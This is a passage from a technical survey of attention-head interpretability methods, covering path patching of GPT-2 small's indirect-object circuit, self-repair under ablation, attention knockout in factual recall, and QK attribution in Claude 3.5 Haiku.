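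For example, let $\sigma = 1$, $u_{\text{Mary}} = (2, 1)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (1, 3)$, so $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} = (1, -2)$.

| Head | Output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, 0.6) | 1.6 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| C | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Head C writes by far the longest vector, but it favours neither name. Head B favours the wrong name. All three heads could have the same attention pattern.

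The calculation covers only a head's direct effect, which is the part of its output that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. A head that helps a later head find "Mary" may have a direct effect near zero even if the model can't solve the task without it.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure how much one head influences another. For each original sentence, they made a second one from the same template with three unrelated names. The second sentence lacks the information needed for the task because no name occurs twice. They then tested the link from a sending head to a receiver, such as the queries of a later head, in three steps.

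1. They ran the model on both sentences and saved every head's output.
2. They ran the original sentence again, replacing the sending head's output with its value from the three-name sentence and holding all other heads at their original values. They recorded what the receiver would get in this run.
3. They ran the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to its recorded value and recomputing everything after it. The fall in the logit difference measures how much the answer depends on the link.

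Ordinary activation patching changes the sending head's effect on every later component at once. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 isolates the chosen link, although the link may still run through MLPs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the method measures the part of the sending head's effect on the logits that doesn't pass through other heads.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards. At each stage, they used path patching to find the heads that mattered, formed hypotheses about what those heads did from their attention patterns, and tested the hypotheses with further experiments. They found a circuit (a part of the model that accounts for a behaviour) containing 26 of the 144 heads. The table lists these heads in the order they act. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

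| Class | Heads | Attends from and to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to the first "John" | "John" came before this word |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to the first | Position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word to the second "John" | Signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
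| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word to "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word to "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Mostly last word to one or both names | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

The name movers have the largest positive direct effects. Their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59, which suggested they copy it to the output. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors at name positions through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. For all three name movers, the original name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

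The negative name movers attend to the same names but lower those names' logits. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV circuits, the heads passed the same copying test 98% of the time. Attention plots therefore can't distinguish heads that promote the correct answer from heads that oppose it. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads reduce the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

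Path patching to the name movers' queries identified the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". From the last word, these heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John". The information they carry from it reduces the name movers' attention to the first "John", although the attention plot alone could suggest that they promote "John" as a possible answer. When Wang and colleagues patched the link from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

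To find out what this information is, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name was repeated, and others changed the order of the first two names. The table gives the logit difference in favour of the correct name after each replacement.

| Name information | Correct position information | Reversed position information |
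|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. Reversing both made the model predict "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

The S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the first "John", so earlier heads must have brought its position to the second "John". Because of the causal mask, the second "John" is the earliest position where the model can detect the repetition. In path patching, four heads at that position strongly affect the S-inhibition heads' values: two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different position information caused at least 88% of the damage from patching the S-inhibition heads, while outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than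 8%.

This result would be hard to guess from the induction heads' attention patterns. On repeated random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 copy the token they attend to, as ordinary induction heads do. In this circuit, they attend to "went", but their output matters because it indicates where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode this position, and they did not check the duplicate-token heads' weight matrices.

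A simpler model can show why the task needs several heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes small models trained on an artificial version of the task. A model with one head could copy names, but it attended about equally to both and gave each a probability of about 0.5. To choose the right name, a model must compare the names before copying one.

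### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads could perform the task alone by replacing every other head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original 3.56. They call this property faithfulness. The 87% does not measure the heads' contribution alone, because the test left the MLPs in place and the model fails without those after the first layer.

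Faithfulness is also a weak test of whether the list of heads is right. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference without the backup heads, the negative heads or the less sharply focused duplicate-token and induction heads. Leaving out heads that oppose the answer can raise the score even though the full model uses those heads.

The completeness test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should lose about the same amount of performance. If a model has two parallel routes to the answer and the circuit includes only one, the circuit can be faithful, but removing that route destroys the circuit's performance and leaves the model's intact. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst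 possible sets, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The model therefore has ways of solving the task that the circuit does not include.

The minimality test checked whether each head makes a difference once a suitable set of other heads is removed. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This rules out heads with no role at all, but 1% is a low threshold.

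Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so repeating the right name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This supports the claim that the circuit relies on repetition, although they acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

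### Other heads compensate for removed ones

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup name movers started to raise the logit for "Mary", and the negative name movers weakened. One of the negative name movers, head 10.7, switched to helping the correct answer. This ablation alone would make the name movers seem almost irrelevant, although they contribute more to the answer than any other heads in the intact model.

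Attention patterns can help to find the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in GPT-2 small that attends to the correct name with a weight of 0.29 in the intact model. The head adds only 0.07 to the logit difference there, but 0.21 once the primary name movers are removed. Attention from the last word to the correct name separated known backups from other heads with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For these heads, the attention pattern indicates a possible role that removing only that head would miss, but it does not show how little the head does in the intact model.

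McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, both by its direct effect on the answer's logit and by the damage from ablating it. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied, even though removing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that use it.

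When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

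Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced with an unrelated output and the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In experiments across several families of models, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. No fixed correction can therefore convert an ablation result into a head's true importance.

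They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final normalization. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, and normalization then scales up everything that is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and a head that contributed 0.5 is removed. The logit falls to 14.5, but if normalization then enlarges it by 2%, it rises to 14.79, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. If the difference between two answers' logits falls from 3.56 to 3.06, the same 2% adds back only about 0.06, so this part of self-repair matters less when researchers compare two answers.

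A newer explanation is that later components were already opposing the head before it was removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this on the indirect-object circuit in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their normal values to their values for the same sentence with the names swapped, and measured the contributions of ten heads in later layers at each step. If backup heads switched on only after a failure, their contributions should stay flat and then jump.

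Seven of the ten heads instead responded in a nearly straight line, and all seven worked against the name movers. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, about seven times the next largest. Earlier research found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When the name movers write less, head 10.7 has less to suppress, which looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line fits their data no better than other smooth curves, and ten heads on one task are a small sample. The gradual response is still good evidence against a switch that operates only in an emergency.

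These later heads seem to be affected by the name movers through their queries. The strength of a head's response correlated with how well its query weights aligned with the name movers' outputs (rank correlation 0.82), but not with the alignment of its key or value weights. Removing a name mover may therefore change where later heads attend, so an attention pattern recorded after an ablation can differ from the one in the intact model.

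Releasing suppression can compensate for removed heads only until little suppression remains. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text, one after another from Pythia-410M. The backup heads' response increased, while suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal.

### Whether a role carries over to other prompts and models

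The role found for a head on one task may not describe what it does on others. The induction heads in this circuit have two uses, and a single head can take part in several unrelated behaviours. Michel and colleagues found that heads that mattered on one test set tended to matter on another, with a correlation above 0.5. But both sets tested the same task, and a head could matter on both while doing different things in each.

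The circuit also does not transfer directly to other models. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that only some of the heads with large direct effects attend to the two names. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports an experiment on EuroLLM 1.7B that set one head's attention between a chosen pair of positions to 0.99. The best single change increased the model's logit difference on the task by more than 57% from a baseline of 5.26, which shows that heads with little attention to a relation can have a large effect when forced to attend to it. Changing heads that already had high attention between the chosen positions generally did not help, but those heads may still be important, since their attention had less room to increase.

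Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked what it takes to show that a head carries a particular piece of information. The study selected heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and dates, and applied four tests:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the type of task from the head's output.
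- **Repair:** restoring the head's original output in the same prompt reverses the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original operation.

Quirke's main example is a set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head.

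Next, Quirke moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose more, by 1.338, when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head's output had therefore carried over some general context rather than a specific instruction to add.

In Quirke's summary of representative cases, none of the eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests passed the fourth, the transfer test. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such heads carry no transferable instruction. In the transfer test, a function vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but failed completely when the prompt explicitly asked for a different operation, as the prompts in the head experiments did. Quirke had no example of an attention head known to pass under those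 conditions, and therefore concludes only that passing the first three tests doesn't imply passing the fourth.

There is stronger evidence of this kind for the S-inhibition heads. Replacing their outputs with those from altered sentences reversed which name GPT-2 small preferred, and separate replacements distinguished the effect of the name from the effect of its position. This transfer was easier than Quirke's because the task and sentence template stayed the same.

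### Sorting attention patterns automatically

Wang and colleagues examined attention patterns by hand, which is impractical for models with thousands of heads and many tasks. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated each pattern as an image and trained a vision model to sort them. They applied this method to three StarCoder2 code-generation models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, the largest of which has 1,920 heads.

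The vision model learned by filling in missing patches of attention patterns from 256-token pieces of Java code. Katzy and colleagues first took the logarithm of the weights, because a few tokens with very large weights would otherwise have dominated training. They then used the vision model to turn each pattern into 512 numbers and grouped similar patterns for each head. The groups included familiar diagonals and vertical stripes, as well as nested squares that they had not seen described before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, so they may reflect something about the code.

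To test whether the groups are informative, they trained a classifier to predict whether the model's next token was correct, using only the group that each head's pattern belonged to. Accuracy ranged from 55% to about 70%, depending on the task. The model was correct on half of the examples, so guessing would score 50%. The patterns contain some information about errors, but for several tasks, including predicting variable names and text strings, the classifier did little better than chance.

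Katzy and colleagues then removed the heads that mattered most to the classifier. They tested each change on 1,000 predictions that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong. For predicting the end of a line, removing a few heads from the 15-billion-parameter model produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions, or 13.6% of the 2,000. The gain could be quite different on ordinary code, which would not have the same balance of right and wrong predictions. When a few hundred heads were removed, the models lost all their correct predictions.

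The improvement occurred whether Katzy and colleagues removed heads whose patterns were associated with correct predictions or heads whose patterns were associated with errors. A pattern's association with correct answers therefore did not show whether the head helped produce them. They present the method as a quick way to choose heads for closer study with techniques such as path patching.

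## Factual recall: cutting attention edges to find when information moves

Ablating an attention head removes what it reads from every position. Geva and colleagues instead developed attention knockout, which blocks chosen attention edges and leaves the rest of the model in place. They used it to find the layers in which information about a particular word reaches the position where the model predicts the next token.

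One use of the method is to study factual recall. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats Music" is the subject, the other words express a relation, and the answer is "Apple". Information about both the subject and the relation has to reach the last position, "by".

### Blocking edges layer by layer

To stop position $t$ from reading position $i$ in layer $\ell$, Geva and colleagues set the attention score to minus infinity in every head of that layer:

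$$s_{ti}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h.$$

The experiment blocked the last position from attending to the subject, the other words or itself in a window of neighbouring layers, in the same way that the causal mask hides later tokens. Moving the window through the network showed how much the probability of the answer changed at each depth.

They tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using windows of 9 layers, and GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using windows of 5. They took prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and kept only those that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

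Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does. This order also held when the relation came first in the prompt, so it doesn't simply follow word order.

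The subject effect is notably large, given that GPT-2's last position could still attend to the subject directly in the other 39 layers. Geva and colleagues also blocked all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived if the subject's last token was left open. Otherwise, it typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. Under the causal mask, the last token is the only part of the subject that can attend to the whole name. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues have since adapted the method to Mamba in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*.

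### What blocking an edge does to the other edges

Blocking an edge before the softmax strengthens every remaining edge, as removing a sink does. The table shows how much this can matter in the three-position example from the background section. It compares masking position 1 before the softmax with setting its weight to zero afterwards. The last column is the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".

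| Change to position 1 | Weights | Output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.556, 0.090) | 0.466 |
| Masked before softmax | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | (1.462, 0.269) | 1.193 |
| Zeroed after softmax | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.489, 0.090) | 0.399 |

Zeroing the attention weight on position 1 removes only what that position delivered, which lowers the logit difference by 0.067. Masking the same edge also divides the other two weights by 1 − 0.665, which nearly triples them, and the logit difference rises by 0.727.

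Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive an approximate formula for the effect of masking. Let $R$ be the set of blocked positions and $g_i$ the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the weight on position $i$. The logit then falls by about

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i\,(g_i - \bar g)}{1 - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i}, \qquad \bar g = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i .$$

If we use the logit difference instead of a single logit, the gradients in the example are 0.1, 2 and −1, and their weighted average is 0.466. For position 1, the formula gives a fall of 0.665 × (0.1 − 0.466) / 0.335 = −0.727, which matches the rise in the table. Masking a position hurts the answer only if that position supports the answer more than the head's positions do on average. Wahba and colleagues used the formula to choose heads in six models that process both images and text. Knocking out these heads'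 attention to the image affected the predicted word more than doing the same to heads chosen by five other criteria.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces a related method, value zeroing, which sets a position's value vector to zero, like the last row of the table. Geva and colleagues describe its blocking effect as effectively the same as knockout's. Both methods stop the position from contributing anything to the head's output, but only knockout changes how much the head takes from other positions.

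The difference is greatest when the blocked position is an attention sink. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first position usually did substantial damage, whatever token was there. When they left it open, the largest drop in probability from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation words around layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Some of the lost effect may have been real, because the first token can belong to the subject or the relation. Relation and subject still had separate peaks in both models, which supports the reported order. But the original percentages probably overstate how much the models depend on the blocked words.

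Later experiments have tried to limit or measure this side effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks attention to everything except the first and current tokens, to keep the model working in a fairly normal range. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cuts edges between a cultural identity and an item associated with it, then cuts the corresponding edges for an identity without that association. It also repeats the original cut 100 times in randomly chosen heads. If only the original cut has a large effect, general disruption is unlikely to be the cause.

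### Three steps from subject to answer

Knockout shows when blocking an edge matters, but not what moves along it. Geva and colleagues combined it with other experiments and proposed that factual recall has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
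3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

For the first step, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the model's output matrix and listed the 50 tokens with the highest scores. In GPT-2, the list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced GPT-2's share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that applying the output matrix to an intermediate layer's vector gives only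 an approximation, particularly in early layers.

The evidence for the second step is mainly the timing of the knockout effects. Replacing later-layer vectors with their earlier-layer versions from the same prompt also did less damage at the relation words than at the subject, which suggests that the relation words need little processing before other positions can use them.

To test the third step, Geva and colleagues used the output matrix to project each attention layer's output at the last position onto the vocabulary, then checked whether the top token matched the model's answer. It matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and 76.7% of GPT-J's, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLPs. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject reduced the attention-layer rate for GPT-2 from 68.2% to 30.2%. Blocking its attention to the non-subject words instead reduced the rate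 to 31.5%.

When an attention layer's top token was the answer, that token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the layer was doing more than copying the vector's strongest token. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV circuit mapped a token of the subject to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Some of the factual knowledge is therefore in the heads' weights, and an attention pattern would show only that the last position attended to the subject.

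The three-step account describes the usual case in these two models. For roughly 30% of prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top token, so the model may have built up the answer gradually or completed it in an MLP.

### Window size and indirect routes

If the last position has already received the subject's information in layer 20, blocking that edge in layer 21 may change little, so Geva and colleagues blocked edges across windows of several layers. When they varied the window from 1 to 21 layers, the two peaks generally stayed in place and the drops grew as the window widened. The exception was GPT-2 with a one-layer window, where blocking the relation words had no significant effect. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. Alternatively, a neighbouring layer may deliver the same information when one layer is blocked.

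Wider windows make the timing less precise. An effect found with a 9-layer window centred on layer 30 could come from any layer between 26 and 34. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of a small transformer that does arithmetic, instead masks a growing block of layers, once from the bottom up and once from the top down. Comparing the two sweeps helps narrow down the layers where the model needs an input.

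A knockout at the last position also leaves indirect routes open. Information about "Beats Music" can move to "owned" in one layer and then to "by" in another, without using the blocked edges. Other heads may also compensate for the loss. Information may therefore have moved even if the effect is small. A large effect shows that the direct edges mattered, but some of it could be damage from the reweighting. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that knockout effects depend on the chosen prompt and layer window, and that masking can raise the probability of the answer by removing a competing signal.

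### Redundant routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examined the first step more closely in two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The experiments used 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model and changed the subject's vectors directly rather than blocking attention edges.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", researchers copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers, which prevented further processing at the subject's positions. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German" after this copying. They then tested which earlier layers the model could skip. At each skipped layer, later positions attended to the subject's vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English". If the model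 still answered "German", it did not need the correct vectors at the skipped layers. The researchers call the remaining set of layers a path.

They also repeated the search without requiring the path to end as early, to see whether later layers could do the same job.

| Result | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
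| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the embedding as a layer. Since the models have 32 and 36 layers, the information is usually available at the subject early, which agrees with Geva and colleagues. This is compatible with the late subject effect in the knockout experiments, because information can be available at the subject long before attention moves it to the last position.

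The results fit less well with the idea that the last position reads one finished vector. Hochman and colleagues gave all later layers the subject's vector from the end of the main path, but gave all earlier layers vectors for the other person. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. On those prompts, other positions apparently also depended on earlier versions of the subject's vector. Some failures could instead come from the other person's vectors interfering with the answer, since the earlier layers received false information, not just less information.

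The alternative paths show that a test that removes one set of layers can fail to detect a model's ability to recall a fact. The researchers added layers to their search one at a time and did not try every combination, so they may have missed some paths. They also don't know whether models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs or only when an intervention forces them to.

### Differences between model families

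In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In one experiment, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, which usually made the model fail, and then restored a clean activation at the subject's last token. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs generally helped the most. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also helped considerably.

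Next, they repeated the restoration but kept one attention or MLP layer in its corrupted state. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed, using the layer where each module's effects were most concentrated.

| Model | MLP layer corrupted | Attention layer corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

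In this test, attention appears least important in the two Qwen-based models, the opposite of the restoration test's result. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to information being able to move through other attention layers when one is unavailable. They then zeroed the attention outputs at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers. In the Qwen-based models, doing this in the early layers sharply reduced the share of subject-related words among the model's top tokens.

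The claim that MLPs perform nearly all of the first step therefore doesn't hold for every model. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large and LLaMA 3.2 3B, so the models don't divide cleanly by family. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers, but their experiments don't distinguish storing a fact from assembling the subject's name. Without early attention, the position of "Music" might never receive the information that the previous word was "Beats", and recall would then fail no matter where the model stored the fact.

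### Deleting information and replacing it

A knockout deletes what an edge carries, while patching in a vector from another prompt gives the model wrong information, which can do more damage. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared the two by replacing the outputs of whole attention blocks and MLPs at the last position, either with zeros or with outputs from another prompt. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranked "Yahoo" first. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" dropped "Yahoo" to 95th.

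For each component, they measured the effect of both interventions as

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and $Y'$ is its value after the intervention. They then subtracted the score for zeros from the score for replacement. A positive result means that wrong content disrupts the model more than missing content does.

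For GPT-2 small's first MLP, the difference was 0.103, and the replacement score was 2.31 times the deletion score. This MLP ranked first among the model's 24 attention blocks and MLPs by replacement, but ninth by zero ablation and 11th by direct logit attribution.

Guo and colleagues varied the replacement prompt to find out what information each component carries. When the two prompts differed in both subject and relation, the replacement score for the first MLP was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. For the attention block in layer 9 (counting from zero), sharing a subject cut the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing a relation hardly changed it. The first MLP therefore carries mostly information about the relation, and the later attention block mostly information about the subject.

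This agrees with the order that Geva and colleagues found, although it doesn't directly show that information about the relation moved to the last position. The first MLP comes after only one attention layer, so its output must depend heavily on the last word of the prompt. Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, so replacing the output with one from such a prompt may leave that word's contribution almost unchanged. The result also depends on the task. For indirect object identification, replacing the first MLP's output did less damage than deleting it, and late attention had the largest positive difference.

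*Represented Is Not Computed* applies the same comparison to attention edges. It first masks a route, then unmasks it and replaces its keys and values with those from another arithmetic problem. If the model then gives the other problem's answer, the route carried information that determines the answer. Masking alone can't show this, because a wrong answer after masking may also come from missing or reweighted inputs.

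### Scoring edges without cutting them

*Information Flow Routes* avoids both deletion and replacement. *Information Flow Routes* treats the vector at each position as a sum of the vectors that reach it: the earlier residual stream and one vector from each position through each head. If $y$ is the sum and $z_j$ is one of its parts, the importance of that part is

$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big),$$

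where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part scores highly if it lies close to the sum. As the method traces back from the prediction, it keeps every edge that scores above a chosen threshold.

In the three-position example, if we leave out the residual stream, the three edges score 0.10, 0.76 and 0.14. Position 1 gets the lowest score even though masking it more than doubles the logit difference. The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it measures what a position delivered but not how that position's key reduced the weight on the others. A vector that points against the sum scores zero, so the method can't show that one head is opposing the rest.

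The main advantage is speed, since the calculation needs only one run of the model. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples of indirect object identification, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. The routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but also included several other heads that were active on almost every prompt. These disappeared when the researchers subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names, which suggests that they serve a general function whose effects patching had cancelled out.

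Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, used this speed to follow factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B, a model with 1,024 heads. They traced routes at 40 points during training and in the final model. The number of heads that regularly appeared in the routes rose from 113 to 423. Heads that served only particular answers changed the most. Even at the last point before the final model, the set of these heads had an overlap of only 0.2 with the final set, where 1 means identical.

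Hakimi and colleagues note that the method avoids self-repair, because it removes nothing that other heads could replace. But it can't identify which heads are redundant, since a head gets the same score whether or not another head could replace it.

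## Claude 3.5 Haiku: explaining why a head attends where it does

Methods that score attention edges with the attention weights held fixed can show what a head delivered, but not why it attended to that position. Anthropic's attribution graphs had the same limitation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs, which diagram the steps a model takes to reach one prediction on one prompt, and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most nodes are features, and the edges show how much one feature contributes to another.

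### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues built each graph in four steps.

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the outputs of the model's MLPs with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They ran the model on a prompt and froze its attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from that run. Error nodes made up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP outputs.
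3. With these values frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of an edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its total effect along every direct path to the later feature.
4. They removed the nodes and edges that had little influence on the prediction.

Freezing the attention patterns makes each contribution well defined but leaves the QK circuit out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that the graphs show what information moved "but not why the model moved that information". In one example, a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affects where heads attend.

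For some prompts, the graph leaves out the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge directly from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but nothing connecting the two occurrences of "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had traced that connection in a two-layer model four years earlier, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method could look like a step backwards.

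### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses a method called QK attribution to explain why a head attends where it does. It works because an attention score multiplies the residual stream at one position by the residual stream at another. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features.

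They first trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The vectors at the attending position $t$ and the attended position $i$ become

$$x_t = \sum_a f_a u_a + b + e_t, \qquad x_i = \sum_c g_c u_c + b + e_i,$$

where $u$ is a feature's direction, $f$ and $g$ are activations, $b$ is a constant bias and $e$ is the error that the features leave. Multiplying out the score gives

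$$s_{ti} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_{a,c} f_a\, g_c\; u_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, u_c \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e\Big).$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. The term is zero unless both features are active, and it can be negative. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size and read the largest. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so this is practical only if a few pairs dominate.

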